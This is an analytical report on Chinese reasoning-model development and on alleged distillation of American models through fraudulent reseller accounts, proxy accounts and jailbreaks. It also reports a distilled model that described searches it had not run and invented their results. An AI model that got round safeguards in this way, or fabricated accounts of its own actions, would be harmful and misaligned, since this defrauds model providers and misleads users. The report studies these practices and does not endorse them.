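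Unlike R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 began with a small set of long worked solutions to imitate. For mathematics, Moonshot also trained a model to check whether an answer matched the known one, because the same answer can be written in many ways. Very long responses hold up a training run, so Moonshot's software could pause one and continue it in the next round. Kimi k1.5 learned from images as well as text, while R1 handled only text.

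*Kimi k1.5* reports a score of 96.2 on MATH-500, a selection of problems from the MATH benchmark. R1 scored 97.3 and o1 scored 96.4. The Kimi model also reached the 94th percentile on the programming site Codeforces, slightly below the other two. Moonshot used this long-reasoning model to improve a second model that gives short answers, which then scored 60.8 on the AIME. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also answered without a long chain of thought, had scored 9.3.

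*Kimi k1.5* claims in its abstract that earlier published work on reinforcement learning had not produced competitive results. If so, Moonshot could not have taken its whole method from the literature, though it could have taken parts, including GRPO's comparison of answers within a group, which DeepSeek had published almost a year earlier.

### Could they have copied o1's outputs?

In January 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, though Fortune (2025) noted that he did not describe the evidence. Copying from o1 is the least likely of the three explanations for the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought, and its announcement included far too few samples to train a model on. A Chinese developer could have collected o1's final answers and summaries, but these leave out most of the false starts and corrections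 that a student model would need to imitate.

R1-Zero's training did not use examples of o1's reasoning. It needed only questions and correct answers, and DeepSeek took its mathematics questions and their known answers from competitions held before 2023. The pre-training text for V3, R1-Zero's base model, ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. That text could have contained answers from OpenAI's earlier models, but none of o1's reasoning. R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical ability before DeepSeek added any examples to imitate.

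This argument relies on DeepSeek's own account, but other laboratories have tried the method. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he can't be completely sure R1 was trained without OpenAI examples. But he says other groups' attempts to replicate the method suggest that it is good enough without them.

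Alibaba published no method for QwQ, so the evidence that it worked out reasoning models for itself is weaker. DeepSeek ran its R1-Zero procedure on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size as QwQ, and got 47.0 percent on the AIME against QwQ's 50.0. Alibaba could therefore have reached about that level without examples from o1, though this doesn't show that it did.

### What the Chinese laboratories had before o1

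DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. The paper is good evidence that the company was already using reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics, but weaker evidence that it was about to build a reasoning model. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, a small gain compared with R1-Zero's. The model had already learned from worked solutions, and a trained reward model scored its answers. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the number of training questions at 144,000.

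GRPO was not the key to o1-level performance either. When DeepSeek compared it on a 16-billion-parameter model with PPO, which OpenAI had published in 2017, PPO did much worse at its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO made the training cheaper and easier to run, but a laboratory could have built a reasoning model without it.

DeepSeek published work closer to R1-Zero in August 2024, a month before o1. It used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model that writes mathematical proofs for a proof-checking program, with a reward of 1 if the program accepted the proof and 0 if it did not. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math a week after o1-preview, too soon for the model to be a response to it, and had trained it with GRPO, using both automatic checking and a reward model. Both companies thus had GRPO and a way to check answers automatically, but neither had published a general-purpose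 model that improved by writing thousands of tokens before it answered.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had the general idea as well. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China* discusses two interviews he gave to the Chinese technology publication 36Kr. In the later one, he named mathematics and code as one of the company's main bets. He said that, like Go, they are closed systems with checkable answers, in which a model might become very intelligent by teaching itself. The interview appeared in Chinese in July 2024, two months before o1. ChinaTalk dates it to November, when the English translation came out.

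OpenAI may have influenced Chinese work on reasoning models even before it released o1 in September 2024. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 it reported on a reasoning project named Strawberry, which became o1. These reports revealed much less than o1 did, but they showed competitors the direction of OpenAI's research.

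### What changed after September 2024

None of the three Chinese laboratories had released a reasoning model before o1, and all three did so within 19 weeks of it. That timing would be a remarkable coincidence if o1 had made no difference. Part of the explanation could be that their base models became good enough at about the same time, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September and DeepSeek finished V3 in December. R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day, but this means little because the Lunar New Year fell nine days later and Chinese companies like to release products before the holiday.

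The best evidence on Moonshot comes from Flood Sung, one of its researchers, who wrote about Kimi k1.5 on the Chinese website Zhihu in early 2025. He recalled that Zhou Xinyu, a Moonshot co-founder, had found more than a year earlier that a small model did very well at long arithmetic after training on long, detailed workings. Moonshot still focused on models that could read long texts, because writing long answers was slow and expensive. Sung wrote that the company reconsidered when o1 came out. So Moonshot already knew that long chains of thought could work, and OpenAI showed that they were worth the money.

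No comparable account exists for DeepSeek, but its paper contains two clues about timing, which support different conclusions. One is in an appendix that DeepSeek added after the first version. It reports that reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The appendix places this "prior to the launch" of o1, so the model could not have been trained on o1's reasoning text. That phrase could refer to DeepSeek's experiment or only to Alibaba's release of the model. If DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's launch, it had the core of its method before OpenAI showed that it worked, which would be strong evidence of independent discovery. If only the model predates o1, the experiment rules out copying but not the possibility that o1's success prompted DeepSeek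 to try the method.

The other clue is the order of DeepSeek's experiments. In the paper, DeepSeek writes that the smaller models failed and that substantial gains came only with larger ones, including a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. This was apparently Qwen2.5-32B, released on 19 September 2024, a week after o1-preview. DeepSeek also writes that promising results with a model of about 30 billion parameters gave it the confidence to move up to the full size of V3. If these are the same experiments, DeepSeek decided to train R1-Zero at full scale after it had seen o1, though it may have started on the problem much earlier.

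DeepSeek's failed experiments suggest that it did not know OpenAI's method. Early in the project, it tried Monte Carlo tree search, which Ericsson had guessed OpenAI used, but could not get the model to improve steadily. It also tried reward models for individual steps, which OpenAI researchers had recommended for mathematics in a 2023 paper, and found that the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. Someone who had learned OpenAI's method from an insider would probably have skipped at least one of these approaches.

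On balance, the evidence fits a demonstration effect on top of substantial earlier work. DeepSeek and Alibaba had most of the components, and Moonshot had an early result that it had set aside. After o1, all three quickly put this work to use. It is much harder to estimate how long they would have taken without o1. If DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B did come before o1, OpenAI may have saved it only a few months.

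### What Mark Chen's statement means

On 28 January 2025 Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek on X for producing an o1-level reasoning model. He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had found while developing o1.

Chen's statement is the best public evidence that R1's method resembles o1's. Unlike outsiders, he knew how OpenAI had trained o1, and he had no obvious motive to flatter DeepSeek, whose success embarrassed OpenAI that week. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek with "new ideas" built on other people's work, in a comment quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. But LeCun was praising published research, and OpenAI had never published the method behind o1.

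Chen was judging from DeepSeek's paper, which describes the method but not how DeepSeek came to choose it. He could tell that DeepSeek had found certain ideas without access to OpenAI's research, but not whether it would have looked for them as hard, or at the same time, without o1. By "independently" he presumably meant that DeepSeek had not copied the method, but o1 could still have strongly influenced DeepSeek by showing that such a model was possible. He also wrote of "some" core ideas, so o1 may use others that DeepSeek didn't find.

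### Records that could settle the question

DeepSeek's paper does not show whether o1 prompted the project or came out when the project was already under way. A technical report explains how to reproduce a model, which doesn't require saying whether a rival's success inspired the work. The paper mentions o1 mainly to compare scores. Its list of contributors credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewards for correct answers produce long chains of thought, but it doesn't date these contributions.

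Internal records would be more informative. Dated training logs for Qwen2-Math-7B would settle what DeepSeek meant in its appendix. If DeepSeek was already training models to write very long answers in August 2024, its claim to independence would be strong. Its chip allocation plans would show whether it moved many chips to reasoning in the weeks after 12 September, and from which projects. Staff lists by project could show whether Alibaba, which has disclosed the least of the three, made a similar shift.

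Interviews can help if they predate o1, as Liang's did, or if the speaker admits that a competitor changed the company's mind, as Sung did. Sung's account is persuasive partly because it doesn't flatter his employer. Other recollections from after o1 need more caution, because a Chinese researcher has reason to stress the company's originality and an OpenAI employee has reason to stress OpenAI's influence.

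The American influence on Chinese reasoning models came from OpenAI. Google released its first reasoning model in December 2024, after DeepSeek and Alibaba had released theirs. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's R1, so it can't have shown Chinese developers that reasoning models work. Google might have shown this if OpenAI hadn't existed, but its model came after OpenAI's o1, so we can't infer from its release date when it would have done so.

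## What does a laboratory gain by training on another's outputs?

Anthropic released its first reasoning model too late to show Chinese developers that such models worked, but those developers could still have trained their own models on Claude's outputs. How much they would have gained depends on which outputs they used. A teacher model can supply word probabilities, written answers, grades or new tasks, and the work left for the developer is different in each case.

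### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation originally meant something narrower than it does in today's disputes. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) as a way to transfer a large network's knowledge to a small one.

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. A student model that trains on these probabilities learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne, which it can't learn from the finished sentence because that contains only "Canberra".

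To make the small probabilities count for more, the method divides each score s by a temperature T before converting it:

pₖ = exp(sₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this gives the ordinary probabilities. At T = 2, the three in the example become 69, 21 and 10 percent. The student's own probabilities, q, go through the same formula, and training reduces a weighted sum of two penalties, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains:

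loss = (1 − λ) × (−log q of the correct token) + λ × T² × (−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ)

The first penalty, calculated at T = 1, is the usual one for giving the correct token a low probability. The second grows as the student's probabilities move away from the teacher's, and λ sets the relative weight of the two penalties. A higher temperature weakens the second penalty's effect on training by a factor of about T², so Hinton and his colleagues multiplied it by T².

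Alibaba has measured how much a model gains from training on a teacher's probabilities. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME after training on a teacher's written answers. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 hours of chip time. From the same starting point, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token, raised the score to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. Distillation probably did better because the teacher's probabilities give feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer.

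Alibaba adds that only distillation increased the share of 2024 AIME problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, from 90.0 to 93.3 percent. That year's two AIME papers have 30 problems in total, so the increase amounts to one problem.

The developer still has to provide the student model, the questions and the chips, and needs access to the teacher's probabilities. Alibaba had that access because it owned the teacher. Any developer can get the same access from an open-weight model such as R1, though the method is awkward if the two models split text into different tokens. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open Olmo 3 model, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed models don't reveal the full probabilities. Chinese developers therefore can't use this method on Claude or GPT-5.

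### Training on written answers

A customer of a closed model can still collect its outputs and train another model to predict them. If the outputs include the closed model's reasoning, the new model can learn how to work through a problem as well as how to present the result. The developer must still supply a good base model, choose the questions and remove bad answers.

DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning, the method it had used for R1-Zero, and the model scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model on 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning, it scored 72.6 percent, not far below R1's own 79.8. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that small models relying on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match those distilled from a stronger model.

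*DAPO* (2025) improved the reinforcement learning algorithm and reached 50 percent, up from 47.0, with the same base model and half as many steps. But distillation also needed much less data than DeepSeek had used. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), Hu, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on one R1 answer to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They kept even the wrong answers, about 15 percent of the total. The table combines their tests with DeepSeek's.

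| How the developer trained Qwen2.5-32B | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 16.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 8,000 questions | 27.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 57,000 questions | 41.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (DeepSeek) | Not given | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 17,000 questions | 50.6% |
| Distillation (Hu and colleagues) | 920 R1 answers | 61.2% |
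| Distillation (DeepSeek) | 800,000 R1 samples | 72.6% |

The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test because it took place after Alibaba released the base model. The student model trained on 920 answers scored 50.0 percent on it, while the best of the three reinforcement-learning models that Hu and colleagues tested scored 33.3 percent. The student's lead was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 60.0 percent to the other model's 57.7.

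So few examples can't have taught the model much mathematics. The base model could already solve 46.9 percent of the 2024 problems with eight attempts at each. It mostly lacked the habit of reconsidering an approach and trying another. The distilled model often wrote "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", as R1 does, while the base model and the reinforcement-learning models rarely did. When Hu and colleagues blocked those words, the distilled model's score fell only somewhat, and it used other expressions of doubt instead. Its answers were also about twelve times as long as the base model's, which gave it more room to find mistakes.

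Other work supports the value of small training sets. *s1* (2025) produced a strong reasoning model by training on 1,000 examples, selected from a pool of 59,000, with reasoning text from a Google model. The starting model was a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already post-trained, so the result owes more to Alibaba's earlier work than Hu and colleagues' does. The s1 model became known for scoring higher when it could think longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes that pattern mainly to the s1 researchers cutting answers short at the lower thinking limits, and also finds it in models that had not been trained on another model's outputs.

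Further gains require far more teacher answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 400,000 answers from a teacher model brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 60 percent on the 2024 AIME. The experimenters estimated that reaching 70 percent would take about two million.

These comparisons show that a small model gains a lot from a much stronger teacher. They are weaker evidence of dependence on American models, since the teacher in most of them was Chinese. After January 2025, a Chinese developer could get examples of mathematical reasoning from R1. An American teacher adds something only where it is better than every Chinese model, or where the Chinese developer has no training of its own yet.

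### The Shanghai experiments with o1

Before R1 came out, Chinese researchers tried to learn directly from OpenAI's reasoning models. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in *O1 Replication Journey*, a paper led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba mathematics model, on solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in more detail, and then on tens of thousands of samples from OpenAI's o1 series.

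The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 21 for the smaller o1-mini. A one-problem lead over o1-preview means little, and the paper gives no score for the Alibaba model before this training, so readers can't tell how much the distillation added.

OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought, but researchers partly worked around this by prompting o1-mini to expand the summaries that OpenAI did show, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024). So hiding the reasoning did not prevent distillation altogether, although the student model remained well behind its teacher.

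The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes the second experiment. The team selected about 5,000 of the o1 answers that contained self-correction, had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese, and trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 examples in the two languages. The examples were all mathematical, but experts' ratings on two sets of 50 planning questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. The model also resisted misleading questions slightly better.

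The student model picked up the teacher's way of thinking, but not its factual knowledge or safety training. On one Chinese test, accuracy fell from 69.1 to 62.7 percent, partly because the model described searches it hadn't run and invented the results. The average score on three safety tests fell from 94.3 to 93.0.

Huang and colleagues, uneasy about their own success with distillation, warned that a laboratory relying on it can't surpass the teacher model, neglects the harder work of inventing training methods, and teaches young researchers to depend on shortcuts. They feared that the few organizations that had mastered the underlying methods would, over time, pull ahead of everyone else. Two months later, DeepSeek and Moonshot published working methods of their own, so at least two Chinese companies had not let distillation replace the work of developing them.

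### What the 2023 research got wrong

In an influential earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that distillation copied little more than style. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly of ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. However, the models sounded like ChatGPT while getting facts wrong, and on tests of knowledge and programming they did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

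A 2023 study of models trained on ChatGPT conversations concluded that only a huge amount of data or a better base model could close the gap. Hu and colleagues found that reasoning, at least, didn't require so much data. They trained a student model on 920 of R1's answers. If those answers were about as long as the ones the student later wrote, they came to some 13 million tokens, less than a tenth of what the 2023 study used. The examples were all mathematics, but the student's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, also rose from 34.9 to 60.0 percent. The ChatGPT conversations in the earlier study contained answers but little of the trial and error that R1 writes out.

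Later results support the 2023 finding about base models. DeepSeek trained student models of different sizes on the same 800,000 samples from R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on the AIME, while the one with 32 billion scored 72.6 percent. The Shanghai results also agree with the 2023 study on factual knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation worked well for a narrow task, and nobody has since contradicted this. Very large data sets are now practical. Alpaca, a well-known set from 2023, has about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has about 10 billion, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*.

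### Using the teacher as a grader

A stronger model can judge which of two travel plans is more helpful, which a program can't check as it would a mathematical answer. Those judgments can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the student model learns which of its own answers are better without seeing how the stronger model would have answered. The developer must still supply the questions, a training system and the student's many attempts. Interconnects notes that generating those attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and that another company's model can't do it for the student.

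DeepSeek used its own V3 as the judge when it trained R1 to be helpful. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and made sure that the winners were not simply the longer answers. It then trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs, so V3 did not have to grade every answer. DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, to keep R1 from exploiting them.

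Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude and used it as a grader in some of them. Lambert considers that number too small to matter. R1-Zero produced 512 answers per training step, so 150,000 grades would have covered fewer than 300 of its 10,400 steps. But DeepSeek needed only about 264,000 judgments for the pairs it kept for its helpfulness reward model. If most of the alleged exchanges were grades, they would have been a substantial share of the data for a similar model.

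### Having the teacher write the tasks

A teacher model can also write the questions. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten trivia questions and answers, repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them at random, and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000 more. The Straits Times reports that, more recently, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. It also reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming work among several AI agents.

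To train a student model on a question, the developer also needs an answer or a way to check the student's attempts. Good questions are still scarce. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that prompts are often the hardest part of the data to obtain, especially those that come with a software environment in which a model can practise. Getting questions from a teacher model would also be hard to detect, because the student never learns to reproduce the teacher's own words.

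### The dispute over the size of the effect

A US official told Reuters, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, goes further than the official, accusing China in Mint of "in effect, stealing the weights" of America's best models. That overstates what distillation provides, because a Chinese company with the actual weights could itself run Claude and read its output probabilities.

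The better argument for a large effect is economic. A competitor can buy finished answers without paying for the experts and failed training runs behind them. American chips also produce the answers, so a company short of chips can keep its own for training.

Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with 20 billion in the worked examples for Olmo 3, and says that amount could meaningfully improve a model. He still doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. Most of its benefit comes early in post-training or in fields new to the developer, and a long programme of filtering and reinforcement learning has to follow. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and some teachers make the student worse. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability.

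Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. For comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Part of the estimate rests on models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI believes learned from R1's output probabilities. DeepSeek instead describes ordinary training on text that R1 generated, which makes the example more relevant to closed American models. Epoch AI also cautions that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

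The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A several-fold saving could be the biggest reason that Chinese companies keep up and still not be enough without their own reinforcement learning. To settle the matter, a Chinese developer would have to post-train the same base model twice, once with American outputs, as it does now, and once with the best substitute it could get for the same total cost, such as answers from its own models, other open-weight models or human experts. It would then test both versions on questions written after their training had ended.

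If the version trained without American outputs scored three points lower on the ECI, at a time when the developer's models were gaining one point a month, those outputs would have been worth three months of progress. To show that they were the main factor, the developer would also have to repeat the test without each of its other advantages, such as its improved algorithms, and find that each loss set it back by less than three months. DeepSeek ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, but its alternative to training on another model's outputs was reinforcement learning on a small model, and a laboratory without American outputs wouldn't be limited to that. No Chinese laboratory has published such a test of a leading model.

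If American companies managed to cut off access, outsiders could learn more about how much Chinese laboratories gain from training on American outputs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. If the American official is right, the companies that had relied most on American outputs should fall further behind and stay there. Comparing them with Chinese companies that had relied less on American outputs would help separate the effect of losing access from that of chip controls, which apply to both groups. A small setback would show that American outputs are replaceable, but it wouldn't show that distillation is useless, because developers could still distill from open-weight models.

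### Can a student overtake its teacher?

Huang and colleagues wrote that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. DeepSeek's results fit this claim, since all six published models distilled from R1 scored below it on the AIME. The Shanghai model's result is also consistent with it, although the paper's subtitle includes the words "Surpassing O1-preview". *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that the model's teacher was o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview on the AIME.

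A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. If a teacher solves a problem once in four attempts, the developer can discard the three failures and train the student only on the success. It can also combine teachers with different strengths, or continue with reinforcement learning after the student has stopped improving from the teacher's outputs. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters passed its 8-billion-parameter teacher's score of 64.5 percent on Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars. This result on one narrow task doesn't show that students can outperform their teachers in general. Lambert gives a broader example from Anthropic, whose mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He credits distillation from Opus for much of this, but he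 is judging from outside the company.

To take the lead, a Chinese developer would have to pass the best American model, which may no longer be the one it learned from. It can't start collecting a model's answers until that model is available, and then it has to train on them, while the American company works on the successor. American companies can also withhold their strongest models and use them internally as teachers. Epoch AI therefore sees distillation mainly as a way to catch up, which makes it easier for a developer to move ahead later with its own innovations. A well-chosen teacher and careful filtering might explain a Chinese model's lead on one type of problem, but a lead across most subjects would be hard to explain without original work by its developer.

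## What is the evidence that Chinese laboratories trained on American outputs?

American companies and government agencies have accused six Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission. The most detailed evidence is in the American companies' server records, but no independent auditor has published an examination of them. Anyone can read Chinese research papers and prompt Chinese models, but doing so usually doesn't reveal what data a developer used to train its best model.

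### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI was the first to complain. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free iPhone app, OpenAI said it had been working with Microsoft to ban accounts it suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported at the time that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people possibly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in the autumn of 2024. That would have been early enough to use the data in training V3, which came out in December.

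Fortune reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser who made the accusation on television, expected American companies to take steps to slow down the "copycat models". OpenAI complained again a year later. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was distilling American models to train R1's successor and had found new ways to hide this, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI did not publish a count of the requests in either year, so outsiders can't judge whether DeepSeek collected enough outputs to affect a model.

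### Anthropic's claims

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the three companies reached the model through resellers.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and other data sent with each request. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other American companies had seen the same people using their systems.

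Knowing who sent the requests doesn't establish what they did with the answers. Chinese engineers may use Claude to write ordinary software, and their employers have to query it to compare it with their own models. DeepSeek tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the V3 report. A single run of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks, takes 50,000 exchanges if the model needs 100 for each task. Three runs would take 150,000, as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

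The content of the requests is harder to explain this way. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material but is of little use in a benchmark. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers and to find replies to politically sensitive questions that Chinese censors would accept. The one prompt Anthropic published, which is an approximation, only tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic concedes that this may look harmless, but says it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

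Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during this period, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that wanted to train on the best model's outputs would do that, but the speed of the switch is weaker evidence than the prompts. Many software developers who wanted the latest model would also have switched that quickly, and a reseller might have switched its customers automatically.

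Anthropic's totals could be too high or too low. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so Anthropic may have attributed some traffic to the wrong people. It also could count only the traffic it detected. Interconnects points out that the same laboratories may have made other, untracked requests, including to other American models.

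Anthropic's largest accusation concerns Alibaba. Euronext (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote on 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The letter alleges that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The operators sought Claude's skill in software engineering and in long tasks that require tools, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

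These figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy human user might have. The case therefore depends on Anthropic's evidence that the accounts were acting together. For Alibaba, "affiliated" also describes a looser link than the one to named researchers in the DeepSeek case. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba also weakens Interconnected's argument that large technology companies need distillation less than independent laboratories do. Interconnected made that argument before Anthropic had accused any large company. If the accusation is true, a company with plenty of its own data still found Claude's answers worth collecting on a very large scale.

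### What the US government added

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum about distillation to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused mainly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to copy American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his figure of "tens of thousands" of proxy accounts. In the memorandum, Kratsios also promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

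The State Department then named companies in a cable to its diplomats. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three that Anthropic named two months earlier. The government may have had its own evidence or may have been repeating Anthropic's.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a much fuller accusation on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six developers of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table gives the main details, and its information on which models Z.ai used comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

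| Developer | Alleged period | Main American models named | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5; GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5; Gemini 2.5; Grok 4 | Reasoning, writing, legal work, use of tools |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 or earlier | Claude 3.7 to Fable 5; GPT-4o and GPT-5; Gemini 2.5; Grok Code Fast | Programming, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models; GPT-5 | Programming, customer service, images |
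| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude models; Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Reasoning, programming |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models; GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Programming, use of tools |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 has led to a separate dispute. Their paragraph on Alibaba covers late 2025, so it does not corroborate what Anthropic told the Senate about the campaign from April to June 2026.

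Parts of the list cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, well after "mid-2025", when DeepSeek supposedly stopped collecting outputs. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. If so, most of the listed models are irrelevant to the January model that made DeepSeek famous.

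The Moonshot list also has smaller oddities. It includes both Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which are two names for one Google model. It also includes GPT-3, a model from 2020 that was far weaker than Moonshot's own, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone use. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the list carefully, but they don't show that the main accusation is false.

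Some of the agencies' information probably came from Anthropic. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies describe prompts asking a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, the technique Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February. Other details would be hard to learn from an American company's logs. The agencies say, for example, that the Chinese developers have systems for checking whether an American company has deliberately made its answers worse. They may have learned this from intelligence work, but they don't say.

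### The "core" of Chinese strategy

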